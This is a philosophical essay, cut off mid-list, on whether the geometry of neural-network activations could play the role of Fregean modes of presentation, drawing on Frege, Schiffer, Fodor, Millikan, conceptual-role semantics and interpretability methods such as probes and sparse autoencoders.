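# Representational Geometry as a Candidate for Modes of Presentation in Neural Networks

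## Background: sense, reference and the shape of activations

A neural network forms a list of numbers for each thing it represents. Representational geometry is the arrangement of these lists, meaning the distances and angles between, for example, the lists for Monday and Tuesday, 3 and 4, or Paris and Rome. In the philosophy of language and mind, a mode of presentation is the way a thinker thinks of a thing, as distinct from the thing itself. The arrangement inside networks is often orderly, with the lists for weekdays on a loop and those for numbers on a curve. This order raises the question of whether geometry could play the role in a network that modes of presentation play in a thinker.

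### Frege's puzzle

The notion goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, whose 1892 essay *On Sense and Reference* opens with a puzzle about identity. Anyone who understands the words can see that "The morning star is the morning star" is true. "The morning star is the evening star" is plainly more informative, because somebody had to discover that the bright body in the sky before sunrise and the one after sunset are the same planet, Venus. But if a name contributes nothing to a sentence except the thing it stands for, both sentences merely identify Venus with Venus, and true statements of the form *a = a* and *a = b* should be equally informative.

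Frege rejected the view that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" differs from "Hesperus is Hesperus" only in using two names for one planet. People attach names to objects by arbitrary convention, so on this view "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would report a fact about naming, whereas astronomers had discovered a fact about the sky. Frege concluded that a name has a sense as well as a referent, and that the sense contains the referent's mode of presentation. "Hesperus" presents Venus as the first light visible in the evening sky, and "Phosphorus" presents it as the last one visible in the morning.

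For Frege, senses are abstract, many people can grasp the same one, and each determines a referent. A referent does not determine a particular sense, since different senses can all refer to Venus. "Mode of presentation" is the looser term, and a thinker might have modes of presentation that don't meet all of Frege's requirements for senses.

In a Frege case, a thinker treats one referent as two because it is presented in two ways. The standard example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* is Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly. Superman is Clark Kent, and logic ordinarily lets us swap two names for the same thing, so it should follow that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly. But that seems false. Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, which explains why she wouldn't draw the conclusion herself. The argument doesn't assume that she knows this, however,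 so it still leads from two true premises to an apparently false conclusion.

The same problem arises in psychological explanations of action. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, start from a rule that everybody relies on: people who want something, and believe they can bring it about, will try to do so, other things being equal. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could avoid it, yet he married Jocasta, who was his mother. If we describe his attitudes only by their referents, he is an exception to the rule. His behaviour fits the rule once we also consider that he thought of her as the queen of Thebes and not as his mother.

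Philosophers use such cases to distinguish coarse-grained from fine-grained content, where content is what a thought or representation conveys. The referent alone determines coarse-grained content, so Lois's thoughts about Superman and about Clark Kent have the same coarse-grained content. They differ in fine-grained content, which also depends on the mode of presentation.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor did not accept that psychology needs the finer grain. He proposed keeping the rule coarse-grained and treating Oedipus as an exception, of the kind that laws outside basic physics always have. Aydede and Robbins reply that exceptions are too easy to claim unless we reserve them for something like rare or pathological cases. Oedipus's case was neither, since on nearly every other occasion he knew who was who. That seems a good reply. It shows that explanations of behaviour must mention something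 finer than the referent, but not what that something is.

### Vehicle and content

One candidate for what distinguishes thoughts with the same referent is their physical form. Philosophers call the state that carries a content its vehicle. "Venus" written in chalk and "Venus" written in ink are different vehicles with the same content. "The morning star" and "the evening star" are also different vehicles, but if Frege was right, their contents differ too, even though they have the same referent. Vehicles can easily differ when their contents don't, so a difference in vehicle is weak evidence of a difference in content.

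Research on neural networks has tended to blur the distinction, mostly through the word "feature". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for people who study the insides of AI models, collects examples from a 2020 paper on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues. That paper says "features are connected by weights", which makes features parts of the network, but it also describes neurons for "dog related features, including heads", which makes them parts of dogs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the ambiguity conflates two research questions: what a model represents, and which of its internal states do the representing. Here "feature" will mean a pattern in activations that an interpreter takes to stand for something.

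Williams and colleagues define content as the external condition that a vehicle represents, which makes content and referent practically the same. Steiner, in *Mental Explicitness*, distinguishes vehicle, content and referent, and holds that a vehicle is about a referent by carrying some content. Only this three-way distinction lets us ask the present question, whether content can change while the referent stays the same.

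Two cautions apply to reading contents off vehicles. The philosopher Susan Hurley (1998) wrote in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism* that the idea that real thought must run on sentence-like machinery because it has a sentence-like structure looks, on its face, like a "vehicle/content confusion". Inferring circular content from a circle of activations could be the same mistake. The other caution is that the vehicle may not be the obvious physical item. Egan notes in *How to Think about Mental Content* that describing something as a symbol or a network node already abstracts from the physics. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) goes further with a worked example in which no set of points in a network's state space can carry the content "the two shapes are the same", so an operation has to be the vehicle instead.

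### What a network offers to inspection

Researchers can read and change any number in a neural network, whereas a brain's representational vehicles, the physical states that carry content, are hard to access. Researchers still need ways to find order in so many numbers.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space of many dimensions. Successive layers then adjust each vector to reflect the surrounding text. For example, "play" ends up with one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play" (Schüle 2024, *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*). The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, every layer adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual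 stream. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) puts the width of this stream at somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model.

The simplest idea about how such a vector carries content is that each concept has its own direction in the space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states this "linear representation hypothesis" formally. If the concepts in play are *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, and each has a vector *c*ᵢ, then the activation is the sum of these vectors, *h* = *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ. At the token "Paris", *h* might be a vector for *city* plus one for *France* plus many others. A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at exact right angles, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. Researchers call the use of these extra directions superposition, and *Capsule Lens*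 (2026) describes it as the explanation for how a network can hold more features than it has dimensions.

Directions suit concepts that can be present to different degrees. For things that come in an order, researchers often find a manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface running through the activations for a whole family of items. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a small network that learns to predict the next picture of a car in a valley. The network's activations for successive positions of the car lie roughly along a curve. The essay also gives the examples of weekdays and months, whose activations form loops in language models.

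We can only see the shape of activations in thousands of dimensions by projecting them onto fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and we can plot the activations along the top two or three. The plot leaves out the other directions, and a striking arrangement in it may have no effect on what the network does.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could identify from its activations which squares held black tiles and which held white.

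Probes find only what researchers thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need features specified in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a very large dictionary, which people or other models then try to label. The largest one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million items, with about 100 active at a time, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Goodfire objects that the method tends to "shatter" manifolds. In one example, a single curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore" was split into 23 items. Their labels included words beginning with "Port", the token "Horde" and geometry problems about triangles, but none mentioned rhyme.

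All these methods reveal what information an activation holds, and causal interventions test whether the network uses it. Researchers change part of an activation, or swap in the corresponding part from another run, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. When they altered the Othello network's activations so that the probe read a white tile on e4 instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. In the valley example, sliding an activation along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill. Moving the activation in a straight line between the points for two car positions garbled the picture or made the car jump to a third position.

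Chalmers connects this division of labour to the philosophy of content, where many theories hold that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, on how later processing uses it, or on both. The distinction matters because a mode of presentation has to affect what a thinker does, and the information a state carries is not enough to show that it has this effect.

### Three codes for the days of the week

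Suppose that three networks each represent the seven weekdays, without error, but in different arrangements.

The first network uses an orthogonal code. Each day is a unit vector at right angles to the other six, so Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. The distance between any two days is √2, about 1.41. The next network uses a circular code, with the days equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. The distance between days *k* steps apart is 2 sin(180° × *k*/7), which gives 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 for one, two and three steps. No two days are more than three steps apart. The last network uses a line code, with Monday at 1, Tuesday at 2, and so on up to Sunday at 7.

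| Pair of days | Orthogonal code | Circular code | Line code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 1.41 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2 |
| Monday and Thursday | 1.41 | 1.95 | 3 |
| Monday and Sunday | 1.41 | 0.87 | 6 |

Only the relative distances within each column matter, since one could shrink the whole line by half without changing them. In the orthogonal code, all the other days are equally far from Monday. In the circular code, Sunday and Tuesday are the closest days to Monday, at equal distances. In the line code, Sunday is the farthest day from Monday, even though it is the day before.

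The codes have the same referents in every network, so "Monday" always stands for Monday. Do the codes then differ in content, or only in the vehicle that carries it?

There is a decent case for "only the vehicle". A probe that computes one score per day and picks the highest can name the day perfectly from any of the three codes, so all three carry the same information about which day it is. A table of seven entries would convert any one code into another. On this view, the codes are like Roman and Arabic numerals. 47 is much easier to multiply than XLVII, but most people would say that they are two notations for one number.

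The case on the other side begins with what a later stage of the network can easily do with each code. The simplest such stage, or read-out, responds when a weighted sum of the coordinates passes a threshold. With the line code, the read-out can pick out Saturday and Sunday, which sit together at one end, but not Sunday and Monday, because any threshold that admits both admits the whole week. With the circular code, it can pick out any unbroken run of days, including Sunday and Monday, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. With the orthogonal code, it can pick out any set of days. A small disturbance to Sunday could turn it into Saturday or Monday on the circle, but only into Saturday on the line, while in the orthogonal code it would be no more likely to produce a neighbouring day than Wednesday. Networks using these codes would therefore tend to generalise differently and make different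 mistakes. Differences of this sort led philosophers to distinguish Oedipus's two ways of thinking of Jocasta.

Neither case is conclusive. The argument from read-outs depends on the read-out being simple, since a more elaborate one could undo every difference in the table. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) observes that the geometry of a representation does not by itself settle how a system combines its concepts or reasons with them. The numeral comparison depends on differences in ease of use never amounting to differences in content, which is part of what is in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mental Representation* remarks on a similar uncertainty in the literature about whether the distinction between conceptual and non-conceptual representation concerns content or merely the style of the vehicle.

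The weekday example also lacks a single thinker with two ways of thinking of the same thing, which Frege's example had. Lois Lane, for instance, has two ways of thinking of one man. Each of the three networks encodes Monday in only one way, so it has no two encodings that could turn out to share a referent. A real Frege case in geometry would require a single network that encodes one referent in two ways and fails to connect them.

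## What a mode of presentation has to do

Before looking for two encodings of one referent in a network, we need to know what would make them two modes of presentation and not merely two vehicles. Philosophers mostly define a mode of presentation by its role, as whatever explains how a rational person can take opposite attitudes to a single thing. Finding something that can play this role is the mode-of-presentation problem, a name that goes back to Stephen Schiffer's *The Mode-of-Presentation Problem* (1990).

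### Frege's constraint

*Naive Russellians and Schiffer's Puzzle* (Rinner 2020) uses the example of Karol Wojtyła, who became Pope John Paul II, to illustrate what a mode of presentation has to do. Ralph is rational and an excellent logician. He knows both names but doesn't know that they belong to the same man, and he sincerely says that Wojtyła is Polish and that John Paul II isn't. So Ralph believes of the same man both that he is Polish and that he isn't. Ralph would have corrected a contradiction if he had noticed one.

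Schiffer's explanation is a principle that he calls Frege's constraint. If a thinker rationally both believes and disbelieves that an object *o* is F, then there are two modes of presentation, *m* and *m*′, such that:

- (a) the thinker believes *o* to be F under *m*;
- (b) the thinker disbelieves *o* to be F under *m*′;
- (c) the thinker does not recognise that *m* and *m*′ present the same object.

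Clause (c) matters because someone who knows that Wojtyła is John Paul II still has both names but can't rationally hold Ralph's pair of beliefs. Rinner points out that the constraint leaves open what *m* and *m*′ are. Anything that plays the role will do, so the constraint doesn't rule out a pattern of activations in advance.

Schiffer found a puzzle about the constraint, even though it looks self-evident. Peter knows that Wojtyła is John Paul II. He also thinks, as many people would, that Ralph believes Wojtyła to be Polish and doesn't believe John Paul II to be Polish. If a name contributes only its bearer to what somebody believes, Peter seems to believe and disbelieve the same thing of one man, namely that Ralph believes him to be Polish. The constraint then requires two modes of presentation that Peter has failed to connect, but he has connected them. The philosopher Nathan Salmon replied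 that the step from Peter's beliefs about Ralph to a belief about Wojtyła is invalid. Rinner constructs a further case to show that, despite this reply, people who hold this view of names must give up the constraint. That is mainly a problem for them, because someone who is open to fine-grained content can keep the constraint and drop the assumption about names.

### Four tests

Frege's constraint and Frege's own notion of sense together suggest four tests for anything that somebody proposes as a mode of presentation:

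1. Two presentations of one referent are possible.
2. The difference between them affects inference or behaviour.
3. The presentation helps fix the referent.
4. Different thinkers can share it.

Short names for these are plurality, effect, reference-fixing and sharing. Plurality follows directly from clauses (a) and (b). Effect comes from the purpose of the constraint, which is to explain why Ralph doesn't draw an obvious conclusion. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) quotes an example about action from Ned Block, a philosopher of mind. Block will jump if he believes "I am in danger of being run over", but he may not if he believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", since he might think he is Napoleon.

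The requirement that a mode of presentation fix reference comes from Frege's view that a sense determines its referent. The constraint requires only that Ralph have two ways of thinking of the Pope, and leaves open what makes them ways of thinking of him. Even some theorists who favor abstract modes of presentation drop the reference-fixing requirement. *Fregean Senses, Modes of Presentation, and Concepts* (Zalta 2001) develops a formal theory in which modes of presentation do not determine the objects they present.

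Shared modes of presentation matter because we generalise across people. Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, observes that people feel safer when they believe that Superman is present, and that this generalisation becomes false if we replace "Superman" with "Clark Kent". If no two people thought of Superman in the same way, it would be hard to see what the generalisation is about. Jerry Fodor wanted psychology to keep its rules coarse-grained, but he still made shareability a non-negotiable condition on concepts, which he called the Publicity Constraint.

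A candidate must satisfy both plurality and effect to be a mode of presentation. If it fails on reference-fixing or sharing, it might still be a mode of presentation, but it wouldn't be a Fregean sense.

### Abstract senses

Frege's own candidate does well on paper, since his account of senses builds in plurality, reference-fixing and sharing.

Frege's senses have the most trouble meeting the requirement that a mode of presentation have effects. Margolis and Laurence argue that abstract objects have no causes or effects, so grasping a sense can't be a causal relation, and nobody has explained what other relation it could be. They add an objection from Fodor. We can think of the number two as the only even prime or as the sum of one and one. If senses are as independent of our minds as numbers are, it's unclear why somebody couldn't think of one sense in two ways, and then believe and disbelieve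 the same thing under it. Frege needs a mode of presentation that is, in Fodor's phrase, "guaranteed to have only one handle".

*Sense, Mentalese, and Ontology* (Beck 2013) defends senses against the charge that they are more suspect than mental symbols because they exist independently of minds. Fodor wants two people to be able to have the same mental symbol, so he treats the symbols in their heads as tokens of one type, like two printed copies of a word. Types are abstract too, which is at least one good reason to doubt the charge. A rock can weigh three kilograms without the number three acting on it, because the number only classifies the rock's weight. If senses classify mental states in the same way, nobody needs to grasp them, whether in one way or several.

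The drawback of this reply is that only the classified states have a causal role. In a network those states would be activations, and a Fregean would still have to say which facts about an activation give it one sense rather than another.

### Symbols told apart by their form

Fodor held that modes of presentation are in the head. On his theory, we think in an inner language, Mentalese, and a concept pairs a referent with a type of Mentalese symbol. Aydede writes the concept of a dog as ⟨dog, #dog#⟩, where #dog# is the symbol. On this view, Oedipus had two symbols for Jocasta, and his mind, like a computer, responded to the form of a symbol and not directly to what it stood for. Margolis and Laurence call these formal properties "mental orthography" because they work like spelling.

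Symbols easily meet the plurality and effect requirements but, by Fodor's design, not the reference-fixing requirement. He thought #dog# refers to dogs because of a lawlike causal relation between dogs and the symbol, and that the symbol's "spelling" contributes nothing to this relation.

Aydede objects that two people can share a symbol only if there is some way to tell when symbols in different heads are of the same type. A common referent isn't enough, since Oedipus's two symbols have that. Physical likeness isn't plausible, and Fodor himself rejected it. That leaves causal role, meaning what tends to produce the symbol and what the symbol tends to produce. But Fodor had long argued against his rivals that no two people's symbols have the same role, because a symbol's role depends on everything else that a person believes. Aydede replies that an inner alphabet common to everybody wouldn't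 help, because we can compare ordinary letters by their shapes, but without physical shape, only causal role is left to determine how somebody spells an inner symbol.

Margolis and Laurence illustrate the problem with the writer George Orwell, whose real name was Eric Blair. Bob connects one concept with the name "George Orwell" and another with "Eric Blair". Anne also connects a concept with "George Orwell". Her concept obviously corresponds to Bob's Orwell concept, but Fodor can't say so, because he can compare concepts only by referent and spelling. Margolis and Laurence suggest he admit that concepts have roles and use the roles to explain such similarities, without making a role part of what a concept is. They think he and his rivals would then disagree about little more than how to classify roles.

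Rupert (2008), in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, tries to do without shared symbols. In his example, a villain attacks while Clark Kent is standing by some television cameras, and many people run away without asking Kent for help. Each of them has two symbols for this man, and the symbols in one head may have nothing in common with those in another. These people share a contrast between their two symbols. In each head, one symbol is linked to representations of a red cape and blue tights, the other is linked to representations of spectacles and mild manners, and only the second is guiding behaviour at that moment. Rupert borrows the idea of a shared contrast from Susan Schneider, who argued that people with two unlinked symbols for one thing will seem to act irrationally whenever success depends on linking them, whatever the symbols are.

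This is a decent answer to Aydede, but it moves the shared element from the symbols to the pattern of links around them. That pattern looks a lot like a conceptual role. Rupert would resist the comparison, since he thinks a thought's content is just what it refers to, and that we mistake patterns of inference for content because we relied on them heavily when we learned words.

Rupert also considers a version of the symbol view that is close to geometry. If the mind is a dynamical system, a mode of presentation might be an attractor, a region of possible states that the system tends to settle into. He expects attractors to differ greatly between people because they depend on each person's innate endowment and experience. This worry applies only partly to artificial networks. Copies of a trained model have the same weights, so the same input produces the same vector in every copy, and the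 copies share symbols in the strictest sense. But two models trained separately have no common coordinates, so Aydede's problem arises again. Distances and angles are then natural to compare, since they don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Conceptual roles

The conceptual role of a representation is the pattern of inferences and other transitions it takes part in. Conceptual roles meet the effect requirement by definition, and they usually meet the plurality requirement, since "the morning star" leads to thoughts about the morning and "the evening star" doesn't. Role theorists disagree about reference-fixing. Some think the role determines the referent, roughly as a description would, while others think causal relations of the kind Fodor proposed determine it. Conceptual roles have trouble meeting the sharing requirement because, as Fodor argued, two people's total roles will never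 match exactly.

Roles also have trouble with some Frege cases. In an example from Margolis and Laurence, Bob hears at a party about a famous writer on politics called Noam Chomsky, and later about a famous writer on linguistics also called Noam Chomsky. He takes them to be two people and forms two concepts. Then he forgets everything except that each of them is a famous writer. The concepts have the same referent and now license the same inferences. Bob can still think that this Chomsky is not that one, while finding it trivial that each Chomsky is identical to himself. Role alone can't explain this, so Margolis and Laurence suggest adding mental orthography.

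In this case, if a vector's position reflected only its role, Bob's two concepts would have the same position. Something else would have to distinguish them, perhaps a small component that works as an arbitrary label.

### Procedures for finding a referent

The mathematician Yiannis Moschovakis gives the most exact proposal. In *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, Moschovakis identifies the sense of an expression with the algorithm that computes its referent. Frege took the referent of a sentence to be its truth value, so the sense of a sentence is an algorithm for finding out whether it is true. Take the sentence

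(∀*x*)(∃*y*)*R*(*x*, *y*) ∨ (∃*z*)*Q*(*z*),

which means that either everything bears the relation *R* to something, or something has the property *Q*. Over a finite collection of things, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each thing in the collection, look for something to which it bears *R*. If every search succeeds, the left half is true.
2. Look through the collection for something that has *Q*. If there is one, the right half is true.
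3. Return "true" if either half is true, and "false" otherwise.

The proposal distinguishes between sentences that other theories treat as synonymous. "1 + 0 = 1" and "There are infinitely many primes" are both true, presumably in every possible world, so a theory that equates meaning with truth across possible worlds gives them the same meaning. But we would check them in quite different ways. The proposal even distinguishes between sentences that have no truth value, because their computations can differ even if neither ever finishes. The instruction for "This sentence is false" is to evaluate the sentence and return the opposite answer, while the instruction for "This sentence is true" is to evaluate the sentence and return the same answer.

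Treating senses as algorithms also makes sameness of sense a mathematical question. "A and B" has the same sense as "B and A", but "not not A" has a more complex sense than "A". Moschovakis proves that, for a formal language with finitely many basic terms interpreted over a fixed structure, a mechanical method can always decide whether two expressions have the same sense. He also distinguishes algorithms from programs, which preserves the distinction between content and vehicle. A program is a piece of text that expresses an algorithm, as a sentence expresses a sense.

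Procedures do very well on reference-fixing, since they are designed to arrive at a referent. They also do well on sharing, because different people or machines can carry out the same algorithm. They are weaker on names. Moschovakis allows that some names may refer directly, in which case his theory would give them a trivial sense that depends only on the referent. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" were such names, they would have the same sense, and Frege's original puzzle would remain unsolved.

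Procedures also have trouble meeting the effect requirement. Nobody could carry out the algorithm above over an infinite collection, and a procedure that thinkers never use doesn't explain what they do. Even a procedure they do use may have little effect on later thought. Somebody can get 42 by remembering that 6 × 7 = 42 or by adding seven six times, and if later thoughts use only the answer, the choice of method will mainly affect speed and the kinds of mistakes made. So a procedure meets the requirement only if the system runs it and the way it runs makes a difference later.

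### Thinking of the same thing as the same

Ruth Millikan's objection applies to all these candidates. In *Images of Identity*, Millikan asks how a mind might mark that two of its representations are of one thing. P. F. Strawson offers one possibility, a map on which each known individual is a dot with lines of information attached. When we learn that Cicero is Tully, we erase one dot and move its lines to the other. A mind might instead repeat an inner word, write an inner equals sign between two words, or make two groups of neurons fire in synchrony.

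Whichever marker a mind uses, representing one thing twice is different from representing it as the same thing again, even if the two representations are exactly alike. You could see an apple on two occasions from the same angle in the same light, and respond identically each time, without recognising it as the same apple. For Millikan, to recognise sameness is to be disposed to combine what the two representations convey. If A is smaller than B, and C is smaller than D, you can infer that A is smaller than D only if you take B and C to be the same. So evidence that a marker is present isn't enough to show that the brain recognises sameness. Synchronous firing, for example, might reliably accompany features of one object and still be a by-product that the brain never uses.

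Strawson's dots raise a problem for modes of presentation. Once the dots for Cicero have merged, a thinker has only one dot for him, and so only one way of thinking of him. Nobody else can think of him in that way, because they would need the very same dot. Millikan tries using ways of recognising Cicero, which people could share, as the modes of presentation. But each dot is linked to many ways of recognising its object, and the map doesn't show which of them supplied which information. So no particular belief about Cicero is tied to a particular mode of presentation.

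Millikan argues that an inner equals sign still merges the two words, although both seem to survive. On her view, two inner tokens are the same word because the mind treats them as the same, and the equals sign makes the mind do this. If the identification was a mistake, the combined word stands ambiguously for two people, and the thinker can't detect this by reflection. She concludes that there is no principled way to count modes of presentation, so they are of no use to anyone who believes in mental representations or who thinks that content depends partly on causes outside the mind.

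The argument is strong against modes of presentation that persist after a thinker has identified the referent. It is less damaging to Frege's constraint, because clause (c) concerns thinkers who have not yet identified it. Millikan grants that two ways of thinking can exist before recognition, for example when you see a friend in the distance, but considers this usually temporary, though Lois Lane's case lasts for years. A network might never fully merge its two encodings of a referent. It could treat them as equivalent in one task but not in another, and then we could count its modes of presentation only relative to a task.

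Millikan's account of recognition also suggests measuring whether information a network learns about a referent through one encoding becomes available through the other. The distance between the two vectors doesn't show this by itself, because vectors can be close together without the network using their closeness as a sign that they represent the same thing.

### Where geometry would fit

Geometry would play a different part for each candidate.

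| Candidate | Main difficulty | What geometry would be |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract senses | Effect | Evidence of which sense an activation expresses |
| Symbols told apart by form | Reference-fixing and sharing | A property of the symbol, like spelling |
| Conceptual roles | Sharing, and cases like Bob's | A summary of the role |
| Procedures | Effect, and plurality for some names | Part of the procedure |

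If geometry is spelling, we need to know which differences count. Activations for the same word vary slightly between sentences, as handwriting does, and which variations matter depends on how later stages of the network respond to them. If geometry summarises a role, it can do so only as far as those stages respond to distances and angles. The weekday codes show how geometry could be part of a procedure. A network with the circular code could find tomorrow by rotating the vector a seventh of a turn, while one with the orthogonal code could use a lookup table. The two networks would give the same answers by different algorithms, and in each algorithm the arrangement of the days would make the next step possible.

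On none of these accounts is a rich encoding enough. Suppose that a network's vector for the number 7 lets a probe recover that 7 is odd, that it is prime and that it comes after 6. This is a lot of information about 7, but so far there is only one way of representing it. Write *v*(*r*) for the network's encoding of a referent *r*, and *f* for the later computation that uses it. The output is *f*(*v*(*r*)). If each referent has exactly one encoding, then the referent settles the output, and anything we explain by mentioning the encoding we could also predict from the referent alone. A mode of presentation has work to do only if there could be two encodings of the same referent, *v*₁(*r*) and *v*₂(*r*), such that for some task

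*f*(*v*₁(*r*)) ≠ *f*(*v*₂(*r*)).

The alternative encoding could come from another network, as with the three weekday codes. This is weaker evidence, because the other network also has a different *f*, and either the encoding or *f* could cause the difference in output.

Even within one network, the inequality can easily hold for reasons other than a difference in mode of presentation. The activations for "7" in "7 apples" and "7 o'clock" lead to different continuations, but that may be because one also carries information about fruit and the other about time. Damaging a vector can also change the output, but if the network then treats the number as 8, the referent has changed. An experiment would have to keep the rest of the subject matter fixed and check that both vectors still stand for 7.

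## From conceptual role to distances between activations

Conceptual roles concern what leads to what, so to treat the distances between a network's activations as a summary of those roles, we need some reason to think that nearby activations play similar roles. Recent arguments about language models tend to pass over this step quickly. Philosophers debated a version of it in the 1990s, when the networks might have only three hidden units, and most of their objections still apply.

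### Meaning as role

*Semantics, conceptual role* (Block, 1998) identifies the meaning of a representation with its role in an agent's perception, thought and decisions. This role includes what a thought would have led to in other circumstances, as well as what it actually leads to. It excludes effects unrelated to meaning, such as any benefit happy thoughts may have for the immune system. Block (1997) traces the theory to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, and its current form to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field.

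Supporters of the theory disagree about what a role includes. Harman includes dealings with the world, so seeing rain and picking up an umbrella are both part of the role of the concept of rain, and that role alone connects the concept to rain. Block includes only what happens inside the body, so he needs a second factor to connect thoughts to things outside it. On this two-factor theory, a thought's role gives it fine-grained content, and its causal relations to the world determine its referent. Either factor can vary without the other. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have different roles but the same referent, while two people who each think "I am in danger" have thoughts with much the same role but different referents.

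Christopher Peacocke works with much smaller roles. On his account, people have the concept of conjunction if they find it compelling, without any further reason, to infer "A and B" from A and B, and to infer A and B individually from "A and B". The referent is whichever function on truth values makes these inferences preserve truth. Here the role fixes the referent, as Frege required of a sense, though it's harder to see what short list of inferences would pick out Venus.

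Small roles are attractive because large ones lead to holism. Block (1996) explains in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that, for a semantic holist, the meaning of a sentence depends on its place in the whole web of sentences that make up a theory. Anyone who learned a new fact about dogs would then mean something slightly different by "dog", so Fodor's objection about sharing applies in full. Atomists think meaning doesn't depend on the web at all, while molecularists think it depends on small parts of the web, which people with different theories can share. Block's example is "chase", which might mean "try to catch" whatever else one believes about chasing. Molecularists face the difficulty of explaining why this link is part of the word's meaning when thousands of others only reflect what people believe.

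Holists can respond to their conclusion by adopting a two-factor theory, so that people at least share referents, or by accepting that a change of belief is a change of meaning. They can also replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. This last reply made geometry look useful, since distances come in degrees.

### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply conceptual-role semantics to systems trained on text. They are answering Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that text alone can't teach meaning. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. If the octopus had to find a coconut, it couldn't, because it has only learned how "coconut" is used with other words.

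The reply is that this argument assumes reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" has a meaning but no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" couldn't have one. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, or intelligent ants that use scents as stamps. In each case, somebody would pay for the stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps, because they already connected "stamp" with "payment".

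Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role that matters only for some concepts. This view is more radical than a two-factor theory and is of limited help with Frege's puzzle, which is about names that do have a referent. But their positive proposal doesn't depend on this view of reference. If meaning is role, we can't determine what a model means by a word from its architecture and training data, and have to look at how its internal states relate to each other. They think a model could learn the right relations from text because human concepts helped to produce the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

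They illustrate a conceptual role with a model that finds it probable that people affix postage stamps to letters, which is a fact about how the model gets from some states to others. Much of the evidence they then cite is instead about geometry, or how states are arranged. It includes analogies between word vectors, the match between distances in a model and human similarity judgements, and the resemblance between the geometry of language models and that of brain activity. Transitions and distances are both relations between internal states, so the word "relate" covers both. But two states can be far apart even though one leads to the other, or close without such a transition. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the arrangement of the states reflects the transitions among them.

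### Position in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland had defended a similar idea, called state-space semantics, since the late 1980s. He proposed that the closeness of two points in a network's activation space captures how similar their meanings are. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses his example of a space for faces. Each face has a position on several dimensions, one of which might be nose width, and faces that are close together in the space look alike to people. If we replace nose width with the weight of the face's owner, closeness no longer predicts which faces look alike. So distance in the space indicates similarity only in the respects that the dimensions stand for.

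Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had made this objection in a 1992 book. If two people's concepts are similar when they have similar positions in the same space, we need to know when two people have the same space. That requires the dimensions to have the same meanings, which they called "the old semantic identity problem back again". Their later paper adds that the dimensions can't get their meanings from positions in the space without a regress. Churchland replied that the dimensions get their meanings from causal relations to the world. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if causal relations can give a dimension such as redness its meaning, they can't do the same for the concept of a dog. A two-factor theorist can answer that causal relations may well settle that a concept refers to dogs, but that the other factor is needed to distinguish two concepts of the same thing.

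Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, tried to meet the 1992 challenge with a measurement. They argued that two spaces should be compared by whether their points stand at the same distances from one another, so we needn't know what the dimensions mean or even how many there are. They presented the same *m* items to both networks and recorded the activation for each item. For each network, they calculated the distance between every pair of activations, which gave *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, and then correlated the two lists. Rotating, shifting or resizing either space does not change the correlation.

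By this measure, two circular weekday codes of different sizes correlate perfectly. A circular code and a line code correlate at about 0.48, because both place most neighbouring days close together but only the circular code does so for Sunday and Monday. The correlation with the orthogonal code is undefined because all of its distances are equal.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data for each sample were measurements of light at different wavelengths, of which they used 12. They encoded these measurements in different ways, as if for species with different sense organs:

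- The "real" encoding had one number between 0 and 1 for each measurement.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each measurement as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
- The "Gaussian" encoding turned each measurement into a bump of activity across five units.
- The "sequential" encoding ignored the measurements and gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit. The list grouped the samples by colour, so the numbers still carried some information about it.

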